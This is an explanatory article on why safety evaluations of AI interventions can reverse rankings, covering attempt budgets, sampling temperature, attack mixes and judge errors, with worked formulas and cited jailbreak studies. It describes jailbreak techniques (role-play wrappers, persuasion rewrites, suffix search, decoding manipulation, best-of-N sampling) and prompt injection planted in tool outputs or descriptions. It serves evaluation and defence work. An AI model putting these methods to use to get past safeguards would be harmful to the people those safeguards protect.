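# When safety interventions change rank: how test conditions decide which one looks best

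## What is a rank reversal, and what can change between two safety tests?

A safety intervention is anything a developer does to an AI model, or puts around it, to make it safer. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs or outputs, remove knowledge from it, or limit what it leaks about the people in its training data. There are several methods for each of these jobs, and developers choose among them by comparing their scores on a test. A rank reversal happens when intervention A scores as safer than intervention B under one set of test conditions but less safe under another.

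In an invented example, two tests measure the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a usable answer, so a lower share is safer. One test allows the attacker one answer per request, and the other allows fifty.

| | One answer per request | Fifty answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 4% | 60% |
| Intervention B | 9% | 35% |
| Safer | A | B |

A tester who ran only the single-answer test would recommend A, and a tester who ran only the fifty-answer test would recommend B. Suppose instead that the results had come out like this:

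| | One answer per request | Fifty answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 4% | 35% |
| Intervention B | 9% | 60% |
| Safer | A | A |

Both interventions still look much worse with fifty answers, but A ranks first either way. This is a level shift, meaning that the scores change with the condition but the order does not.

The two cases differ in how the margin, A's score minus B's, changes. It goes from −5 points to +25 in the reversal, and from −5 to −25 in the level shift. The order flips only if the new conditions worsen the leader's score relative to its rival's by more than the original lead. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) gives this criterion for a problem in biology, and it applies here unchanged. If the fifty-answer test had produced 58% for A and 60% for B, the margin would have moved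 three points against A, and A would still have won by two.

In decision analysis, "rank reversal" means that the order of the options changes after a modification that ought not to matter, typically adding or removing an option. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reviews this sense of the term. In a safety comparison, by contrast, the list of interventions stays the same and the test changes.

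### Four kinds of intervention

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing rather than complying, until it is likely to refuse. The simplest test is to send the model harmful requests in plain words and count how many it answers.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past those refusals, for instance by hiding the request inside a role-play or a cipher. A jailbreak defence tries to stop such prompts from working. It can be a filter on the prompts, a filter on the answers, or extra training on attack prompts. To test a defence, researchers send the model harmful requests in disguise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) send every request both plain and disguised. They call the drop in the share of safe responses from plain to disguised requests the resilience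 gap. Keeping both measurements is sensible because a model can do well on plain requests and badly on disguised ones.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as a copyrighted book or material on making pathogens. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this but is too expensive for large models, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights. To test the result, evaluators ask the model about the removed material and score how much it still gets right. They usually also score it on material it should have kept.

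A privacy defence leaves the model's general knowledge in place and is meant to hide whose records it came from. One common method adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. In the standard test, called membership inference, an attacker who has a record queries the model and tries to tell whether that record was in the training data. The defence does well if the attacker can do little better than guess.

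"Safer" therefore means something different for each kind of intervention, so nobody would rank an unlearning method against a privacy defence. Rankings can reverse only between interventions meant to do the same job.

### What the tester fixes

An evaluation condition is a choice the tester makes that is not part of the intervention. Tests involve more of these choices than a reader would guess from a single published score.

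| Choice | One possible setting | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Plainly worded requests about weapons | Requests across many kinds of harm |
| Decoding | Always the most probable token | Random draws at temperature 0.8 |
| Attempt budget | One answer per goal | Up to 100 answers per goal |
| Attacker | A static list of published jailbreaks | An adaptive attacker who tunes prompts against this defence |
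| Where the attack enters | The user's message | Text that a software tool returns to the model |
| Judge | A list of refusal phrases | A second model with a scoring guide |
| Metric | Average over everyone in the data | Rate for the people easiest to identify |
| Usefulness to keep | No requirement | Ordinary tasks must still succeed 95% as often |

Where the attack enters matters mostly for agents, which are models that call tools such as a calendar or a search engine. An attacker can plant instructions in what a tool returns, or in the description the model uses to learn what the tool is for. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, call these the data surface and the schema surface. A filter that checks only tool outputs will miss an instruction planted in a tool description.

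Usefulness belongs in the table because a developer can always make a model safer by making it refuse more. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." If a tester sets no minimum for usefulness, a model that refuses everything will rank first.

It is not always clear whether a setting is part of the intervention or a test condition. If a company serves its model only at one fixed temperature, that temperature is part of the product, and testers should use it. But if the company publishes the weights, users choose the temperature themselves, so testers have to decide which users to imitate.

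### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a procedure called the decoder uses the scores to choose one. Suppose only three tokens could begin the answer to some harmful request: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Sure" with a score of 1, and "Well" with a score of 0.

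Under greedy decoding the decoder takes the top token, so the answer opens with "Sorry" every time. Under sampling it draws at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores $z_i$ and on a number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the three tokens this gives:

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
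| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software usually treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to decode greedily (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens before drawing one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling, to keep rare tokens from derailing a text. The decoder sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1 with $p = 0.9$, "Sorry" and "Sure" together reach 91.0%, so "Well" drops out and the other two rescale to 73.1% and 26.9%, which makes "Sure" slightly more likely than before. With $p = 0.6$, "Sorry" passes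 the threshold alone, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

Depending on the settings the tester picked, the same model with the same weights can open with "Sure" in none of its answers, an eighth of them, or nearly a third. The model then draws every later token in the same way, and each choice affects the next.

Testers often choose greedy decoding because it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, and it nearly does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining differences to numerical precision, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces them to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. Either can change token scores slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

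### Attempts, judges and the attack success rate

A goal is one harmful thing an attacker wants from the model. The attempt budget, $k$, is how many answers the tester draws for each goal before counting that goal as resisted. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two versions that are easy to confuse.

Say a tester has ten goals and draws five answers for each, and six of the fifty answers are harmful. Per attempt, the ASR is 6 out of 50, or 12%. Per goal, the attacker wins a goal if any of its five answers is harmful, so the result depends on where the six fell. If they landed on six different goals, the ASR is 60%. If five landed on one goal and the sixth on another, it is 20%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the per-goal version in essentially this form:

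$$\text{ASR}_{J,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le k\,\big]$$

There are $n$ goals, $q_i$ is the $i$-th goal, and $y_{it}$ is the model's $t$-th answer to that goal. $J$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests the share of attacks that succeed, when the published figure is a share of goals. Maple and colleagues, however, define ASR as a share of responses, so readers have to check which definition is in use. The per-goal version also ignores effort. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, a goal counts once whether the attack succeeded on the first query or used the whole query budget. For a given sequence of answers, a larger budget $k$ can only raise the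 per-goal rate or leave it unchanged. Two per-goal scores with different budgets therefore estimate different quantities, which statisticians call estimands.

Everything above takes the verdict $J$ for granted. The judge is whatever decides that an answer counts as a success for the attacker, and it can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. The crudest rule looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success when it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues set this beside a classifier that learned from human preferences and a language model that follows a published scoring guide, StrongREJECT. Under that guide the judge records whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, $s$ and $c$, from 1 to 5. The combined score is

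$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. Imagine that an attacker requests a phishing email and gets a cheerful paragraph on what phishing is. The phrase list finds no refusal and records a success. With 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, the scoring guide gives 0.125, a failure. The two judges have different notions of harm, and neither has made a slip by its own standard.

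Membership inference needs no such interpretation, because the tester knows which records were in the training data, but the choice of metric can still change the ranking. Average accuracy treats every record alike. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate measures the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. If the tester has 1,000 records from outside the training data and allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker may wrongly flag only one of them.

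### Counting the reversals in a longer list

With more than two interventions, the order can change a little or a lot. The pairwise inversion rate measures how much: it is the share of all pairs whose order differs between two conditions. Add two more invented interventions to A and B:

| | One answer per request | Fifty answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% |
| B | 9% | 35% |
| C | 15% | 80% |
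| D | 22% | 70% |

Four interventions make six pairs (in general, $n$ interventions make $n(n-1)/2$). A and B swap places, and so do C and D. The other four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) keep their order, so two of six pairs have inverted, a rate of 33%.

This rate is best compared with 50%, because two unrelated rankings will disagree on about half of all pairs. A rate near 50% means that the order under one condition doesn't help predict the order under the other. At 100%, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, so knowing one is enough to predict the other. The rate is less reliable for short lists. For example, two unrelated rankings of four interventions will agree completely by chance one time in 24. Measurement noise can also reverse a pair when the scores are close.

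Comparing rankings requires a rule for ties. Sakib and colleagues compare the sign of the difference under each condition, so their formula counts a pair as inverted if it ties in one condition but not the other. *SafetyRepro* (2026) uses "strict reversal" to mean a real change of winner and keeps ties separate. Only the strict sense matches the definition of a rank reversal.

The rate also counts every pair equally, even though someone choosing the best of the four only cares about changes in first place. A swap between A and B alone would give the same 17% rate as a swap between C and D alone, but only the first would change the choice.

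### Who needs the order and who needs the level

A developer who can use only one intervention needs to know which is best, so only the order of the scores matters. That order stays the same if a judge inflates every score by ten points, or if harsher prompts lower every score equally. When a rank reversal occurs, a developer who relied on the wrong condition will choose the worse intervention and have a test result that favours it.

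The order of the interventions does not determine whether the model should be deployed at all. In the level-shift table, A beats B under both conditions, but an attacker with fifty tries still gets 35% of what they ask for. Most of the grades that Maple and colleagues assign depend on the ratio of a system's rate of violating responses to a reference system's. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, so 10% against a reference of 20% gets the same grade as 1% against 2%. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is at most 0.1% violating responses. A hospital deciding whether to give patients a chatbot would want to know whether its rate was 10% or 1%.

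## How can the safer of two interventions become the less safe one?

Three mechanisms can reverse the safety ranking of two interventions even when the tester has unlimited data. The interventions may spread their failures differently across the harmful goals, which matters once an attacker gets several attempts. They may be weak against different attacks, so which one looks safer depends on how often each attack appears in the test. Or the judge may make more mistakes on one intervention's answers than on the other's. Interventions A, B, C and D below are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

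### Concentrated and spread-out weaknesses

Suppose A is a filter that completely blocks nine out of ten harmful goals, but on the rest, each answer has a 50% chance of being harmful. B is a form of refusal training that leaves each answer with a 2% chance of being harmful, whatever the goal. With one answer per goal, A's attack success rate is 10% × 0.5 = 5% and B's is 2%, so B looks safer.

Now let the attacker try again. Write $p$ for the chance that a single answer to a given goal is harmful. If the answers are independent draws, the chance that $k$ of them in a row are all harmless is $(1-p)^k$, and the attacker gets at least one harmful answer with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The per-goal ASR is the average of this over all $m$ goals:

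$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same expression for models that get repeated tries at maths problems and for attackers who get repeated tries at a jailbreak. For A and B it gives:

| Attempts per goal | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.00% | B |
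| 2 | 7.50% | 3.96% | B |
| 5 | 9.69% | 9.61% | B |
| 6 | 9.84% | 11.42% | A |
| 10 | 9.99% | 18.29% | A |
| 100 | 10.00% | 86.74% | A |

B is safer if the attacker gets five attempts or fewer, and A is safer from six onward. Against A, attacks on about 10% of goals succeed almost immediately, and further attempts gain nothing because attacks on the other 90% never succeed. Against B, each attempt has a small chance of success on any goal, so an attacker who makes a hundred attempts per goal achieves most of them.

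Testers should apply the formula to each goal before averaging. A's average $p$ is 5%, and putting that into $1-(1-p)^{100}$ would predict an ASR of 99.4%, when the real one is 10%.

At $k=1$ the formula reduces to the average of $p$, so a single-attempt test doesn't show how the failures are spread. As $k$ grows, $(1-p)^k$ approaches 0 for any goal with $p$ above 0 and stays at 1 for any goal with $p=0$. The ASR therefore levels off at 1 minus the share of goals with $p=0$, which is 10% for A and 100% for B.

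A $p$ of exactly zero is hard to achieve. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can in principle produce any answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, suggest that hard refusals, safety filters and constrained decoding could make a goal truly unbreakable. In practice, a small enough $p$ has much the same effect. An attacker with $k$ attempts has about a 63% chance of breaking a goal with $p = 1/k$, but only about a 1% chance if $p$ is a hundred times smaller. So the ASR at budget $k$ is, very roughly, the share of goals with $p$ above $1/k$.

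### The goals that almost never fail

Crossings don't need exact zeros either. Feng and colleagues model the spread of $p$ over goals as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They show that for large $k$

$$1-\text{ASR}_k \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The left side is the share of goals still standing. It falls slowly when $\alpha$ is small, which is when many goals have a $p$ close to 0. If two interventions have different values of $\alpha$, the one with the smaller value is safer at large enough budgets, whatever their single-attempt scores.

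For example, intervention C could have $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.8$, and D could have $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=19$. The mean of a Beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so C fails on 10% of single attempts and D on 5%. Every goal can be broken under both interventions, but at 100 attempts C has an ASR of about 57% and D about 84%.

Real models differ in this part of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single-attempt success rates on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. Most of the leading models had a long tail of prompts with very low $p$. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, had no such tail, because the attack broke every prompt within the sampling budget. The ASR for Llama 3 8B also rose much faster with extra attempts than it did for the other models.

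Feng and colleagues also observed a crossing, though between two attacks rather than two interventions. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a prompt did worse on a single attempt than adding suffixes written by a model trained for the purpose, but it had overtaken them by 15 attempts. The formula applies whether an attack or a defence changes the $p_i$, so this is decent evidence that the mechanism operates outside invented examples. We need the sampling experiments to tell whether it reverses the ranking of interventions in practice.

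### When the curves cannot cross

Sometimes a tester can rule out a crossing for every budget at once. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $S(t)$ be the share of goals with $p$ above $t$. Then the within-$k$ formula can take another form:

$$\text{ASR}_k = \int_0^1 k(1-t)^{k-1}\,S(t)\,dt$$

The weight $k(1-t)^{k-1}$ is never negative, and it is the same for both interventions. If A's share is no larger than B's at every threshold, A's ASR can be no higher than B's at any budget, and the curves cannot cross. Statisticians say in this case that B's distribution of $p$ stochastically dominates A's. (The dominating distribution is the one with the larger values, which here belongs to the less safe intervention.)

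The filter and the refusal training fail this condition. At a threshold of 1%, 10% of A's goals and all of B's goals are above the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, 10% of A's goals are still above it, but none of B's are. Neither distribution dominates, so a crossing is possible.

The ranking does not always reverse, though. If the filter missed only 2% of goals instead of 10%, its ASR would be 1% on a single attempt and would never exceed 2%, while B's starts at 2% and climbs. A would be safer at every budget even though neither distribution dominates the other.

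The integral also shows why A and B don't swap back. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ attempts multiplies the weight at each threshold by $1-t$, apart from a constant, so low thresholds count for relatively more. A's curve $S(t)$ is below B's at thresholds under 2% and above it at higher ones. Once A's advantage at low thresholds outweighs its disadvantage at high ones, A stays safer, because further attempts only increase the relative weight of the low thresholds. If the two curves crossed several times, the ranking could also change several times.

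All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ stays fixed for each goal. Those assumptions are reasonable for a tester who repeatedly sends the same prompt at the same sampling settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that near-duplicate prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

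### Estimating every budget from one batch

The tester cannot observe $p$ directly, but can draw $n$ answers for a goal and count the number $c$ that are harmful. Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives estimates that are too low on average.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p=0.1$, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. But if a tester estimates $p$ from ten answers and puts that estimate into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, with $k=10$ attempts, the result averages only 49% over many repetitions of the test. This is too low because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, so a batch with too many successes raises the estimate by less than a batch with too few lowers it.

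*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced a test of programming ability, gives an estimator without this bias:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}_k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ that are all harmless. The fraction is the share of $k$-answer batches in which the attacker never succeeds. Each possible batch is a fair trial of $k$ attempts, so using all of them gives an estimate that is correct on average. If fewer than $k$ of the answers are harmless, every batch contains a success and the estimate is 1.

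With 100 answers of which 2 are harmful, for instance, the estimate for ten attempts is

$$1-\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1-\frac{90\times 89}{100\times 99} = 19.1\%$$

The plug-in figure would be 18.3%. The difference is small here because $n$ is ten times $k$.

The tester repeats the calculation for each goal and averages the results. The same 100 answers serve for every $k$ from 1 to 100, so each intervention needs only one batch per goal to give its whole curve, and the tester can look for a crossing without running a separate test at each budget. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to unlearning, where a success is an answer that reveals the supposedly forgotten material. The paper proves that the estimates vary no more from run to run than those from the simpler method of drawing exactly $k$ answers and checking for a success, and it reports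 that about 200 answers per question give stable estimates.

The estimator still assumes that draws are independent, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$. The estimator also can't be used for budgets beyond $n$. This limit matters for goals with no observed successes, because a goal with none in 100 attempts might have $p=0$, but a goal with $p=0.02$ would also show none 13% of the time. To estimate the ASR at larger budgets, a tester has to assume a shape for the distribution of $p$. Feng and colleagues used their Beta model to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 answers per goal. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the plug-in method.

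### A different mix of attacks

The ranking can also reverse when the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose a test contains two attacks, X and Y. Against A, X succeeds on 0% of goals and Y on 40%, while against B each succeeds on 20%.

| Share of the test that is attack Y | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 20% | A |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| 75% | 30% | 20% | B |

If $w$ is the share of Y in the test, A scores $0.4w$ and B scores 0.2 for any $w$, so A looks safer when Y makes up less than half of the test. In general, if A leads by $d_X$ points on X and trails by $d_Y$ points on Y, the order flips at $w = d_X/(d_X+d_Y)$. If one intervention is at least as safe as the other against every attack in the test, changing the mix cannot reverse their order.

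Nguyen and colleagues report results that fit this pattern, but for two models rather than two interventions. They tested eight attacks on the open models Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests. Under their scoring-guide judge, DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, succeeded on 32% of requests against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 100% against Vicuna and 36% against Qwen3. If a test used only these two attacks, Vicuna would rank as safer when PAP made up less than about 22% of the test, and Qwen3 would rank as safer when PAP made up more.

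This example is weaker than it looks, because Vicuna did better than Qwen3 on only one of the eight attacks, DeepInception, and by nine requests out of 50 in a single run. With all eight attacks weighted equally, the averages are 47% for Vicuna and 23% for Qwen3. Vicuna would rank as safer only if a tester gave DeepInception much more weight than the other attacks.

The kinds of harm in a test act as weights in the same way. An intervention that is strong on weapons and weak on fraud will do well on a test full of weapons questions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the difficulty of the prompts can also differ between categories, since nobody calibrates them, so one category may be like a beginner's exam and another like a graduate-level one. They consider it reasonable to weight prompts by how often they occur in real use, and this is a sensible way to estimate how much harm ordinary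 use will cause.

Averaging over the test's mix of attacks is less sensible when the attacker can choose. Someone who knows that A is vulnerable to Y will use Y and succeed on 40% of goals. Against B, either attack succeeds on only 20%. If the attacker tries both attacks on every goal, A still fails on 40%, while B fails on between 20% and 40%, depending on whether X and Y break the same goals. B is then at least as safe as A, whatever mix the original test used.

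### A judge that errs more on one intervention

So far the judge has been perfect. A real judge has two error rates. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it correctly counts as successes for the attacker, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate on single attempts is $a$, the expected score is

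$$\text{score} = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Suppose A's true rate is 10% and B's is 15%. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers from either, but it wrongly flags 20% of A's harmless answers and only 5% of B's. With 2,000 answers from each:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful answers the judge counts | 180 | 270 |
| Harmless answers the judge counts | 360 | 85 |
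| Reported score | 27% | 17.75% |
| True rate | 10% | 15% |

A is safer and gets the worse score. Most of the "successes" against it are mistakes.

A difference like this could easily arise between two interventions. If A trains the model to give harmless general information instead of a flat refusal, a judge that searches for refusal phrases will flag many of its answers as harmful but pass B's standard apologies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case involving different models, in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

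When the error rates are the same for both interventions, the order survives. Rearranging the formula gives $\text{score} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a$, so the difference between the two scores is

$$\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(a_A-a_B)$$

As long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, the factor in front (TPR − FPR) is positive, so the measured difference has the same sign as the true one. But the measured difference is smaller. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.5 points, which is harder to tell from noise.

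A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Most of the judge's errors are then missed harms on the first system and false alarms on the second. Readers can't rule this out when a paper reports only the judge's overall accuracy.

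False positives matter more as interventions improve, because there are more harmless answers for the judge to get wrong. In the 10% and 15% example, if B's FPR were 5%, A's FPR would have to be nearly 10% to reverse the order. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, with the same TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 2% for A and 1% for B would be enough, giving scores of 2.88% for A and 2.78% for B.

A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 attempts even if every answer were harmless, assuming its errors are independent. A goal with $p=0$ then looks breakable, and the levelling-off that made A safe in the first example disappears from the scores.

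Equal error rates don't guarantee the correct order either when each goal gets several attempts. Let A again leave 10% of goals at $p=0.5$ and the rest at 0, and let C leave every goal at $p=0.003$. With 50 attempts, the true ASRs are 10% for A and 13.9% for C. Suppose the judge misses half of all harmful answers, independently each time, and never raises a false alarm. It then reports 10% for A and 7.2% for C, so C looks safer. Each of A's weak goals yields about 25 harmful answers, and the judge is almost certain to catch at least one. A successful attack on C usually yields only one harmful answer, which the judge has a 50% chance of missing.

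### What would remain with a perfect judge

If the tester in the 2,000-answer example had a judge that never erred, the scores would be 10% and 15% and the reversal would be gone. It was an artefact of measurement. The tester can also remove it without new attacks, by labelling a sample of each intervention's answers by hand, estimating the two error rates separately for each, and solving the formula for $a$:

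$$a = \frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For A this gives (27 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 10%, and for B (17.75 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 15%. The correction depends on the accuracy of the labels, and it magnifies any error in them when the TPR and FPR are close.

Even a perfect judge would not remove the other reversals, because they reflect real differences between the interventions. The filter fails more often than the refusal training on a first attempt, but is less likely to fail against an attacker who tries a hundred times. Similarly, an intervention that blocks X and struggles with Y is safer where X is common. More careful scoring cannot settle which intervention to use, because the developer also needs to know how many attempts attackers will make and which attacks they will choose.

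Some disagreements between judges also reflect real differences between the interventions. A judge's true positive rate is defined only once someone has decided what counts as a success. If a refusal-phrase list and a scoring guide rank two interventions differently because they define success differently, hand-labelling will not reconcile them until the tester has chosen a definition. The same applies when one privacy test scores the average person and another scores the most exposed.

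## Does the order change when answers are sampled, or when many attempts are allowed?

Changing the decoder or allowing more attempts can move a safety score by tens of points, but in published comparisons it has seldom changed which intervention scores best. Where it has, the interventions were usually almost tied already. The evidence is thin because most studies of decoding compare models or attacks, or test only one defence. Only one of the studies below ranks several defences at several temperatures.

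### Refusals that vary from draw to draw

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and compliance. For each of the four models, between 18% and 28% of prompts got answers in more than one category.

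The verdict on a single answer matched the verdict on many samples 92.4% of the time when the samples came from all four temperatures, and 94.2–97.7% of the time at a fixed temperature. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which raises agreement above 97%. That is good advice for learning what a model usually does, but it helps little with rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time, three answers will include a harmful one only about 6% of the time.

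The four models do change places in this study. The table gives the share of prompts on which the verdict changed between seeds at the same temperature:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Llama drops from second place to last, and three of the six pairs of models change order. Llama goes from 7 points ahead of Qwen 3 to 5 points behind, which is probably not chance with 876 prompts. But stability doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that complied with every request would be perfectly stable. Gemma, the most stable of the four, also refused least often, 78.6% of the time against 92.5% for Qwen 3. This reversal is between models, and nobody should choose a safety intervention on stability alone.

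The unstable verdicts also cluster by topic. On 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same verdict, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. The results of a test with many borderline requests will therefore depend more on the decoder than the results of a test with clearly harmful requests.

### Forty-nine settings, forty-nine answers each

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2024), Huang and colleagues reported that open models became far more likely to comply with harmful requests when the attacker varied only the decoding settings: temperature, top-p and top-k. The $k$ in top-k is the number of most probable tokens that the sampler draws from, and is unrelated to the number of attempts allowed.

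Their attacker also got many more attempts than a greedy test allows. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to separate the two effects. They used the same 100 prompts and two of the same models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They drew 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 decoding settings.

With one answer scored per prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 49 answers was harmful, the ASR rose with temperature and as top-k and top-p allowed more tokens.

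Both results can hold because a higher temperature spread the failures over more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others that had practically never succeeded began to do so occasionally. The average barely moved. Invented numbers show how large the effect can be:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on 20 weak prompts | 100% | 76% |
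| Chance of success on the other 80 | 0% | 6% |
| ASR with one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| ASR with 49 attempts | 20% | 96% |

At 6% per attempt, each of the 80 stronger prompts has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues did not compare interventions in this experiment, so it shows a change in level, not in rank. But two interventions tested at the same temperature could produce the same two columns, and a tester who drew one answer per prompt would call them tied.

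### One answer against the best of 392

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that these figures measure different things. For the 89%, the attacker drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, whereas for the 31% the attacker drew a single answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent draws 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the gap which attack is stronger. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well.

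Chouldechova and colleagues found that giving every method the same number of attempts would probably change the order in a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. That study gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request, but gave the baseline, the harmful request in plain words, only one. On the smaller Llama 2, the baseline scored 31%, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the others below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request at temperature 2.0, the baseline reached 83%, which would put it ahead of most of the jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 20 points. Nguyen and colleagues also report much higher success from 100 answers to unchanged requests than from one.

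These rankings are of attacks, but they show that unequal budgets alone can produce an order. The same would happen if a developer tested a new defence with one attempt and quoted a rival's score from a test with fifty. Even with equal budgets, a tester who chooses the budget after seeing the scores can choose the winner if two curves cross. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* to fix a sequence of budgets before the test and report the results for all of them.

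A stable score across repeated runs doesn't show how often agents would fail if more attempts were allowed. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of 155 safety cases for AI agents, three runs gave a fairly stable overall attack success rate (ASR). If, for example, 30% of cases failed in each run, the share that failed at least once in three runs could be anywhere from 30%, if the same cases failed each time, to 90%, if different ones did. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, has each agent attempt each task four times and gives an ASR for every budget from one to four attempts, so readers can check whether two models change rank as more attempts are allowed.

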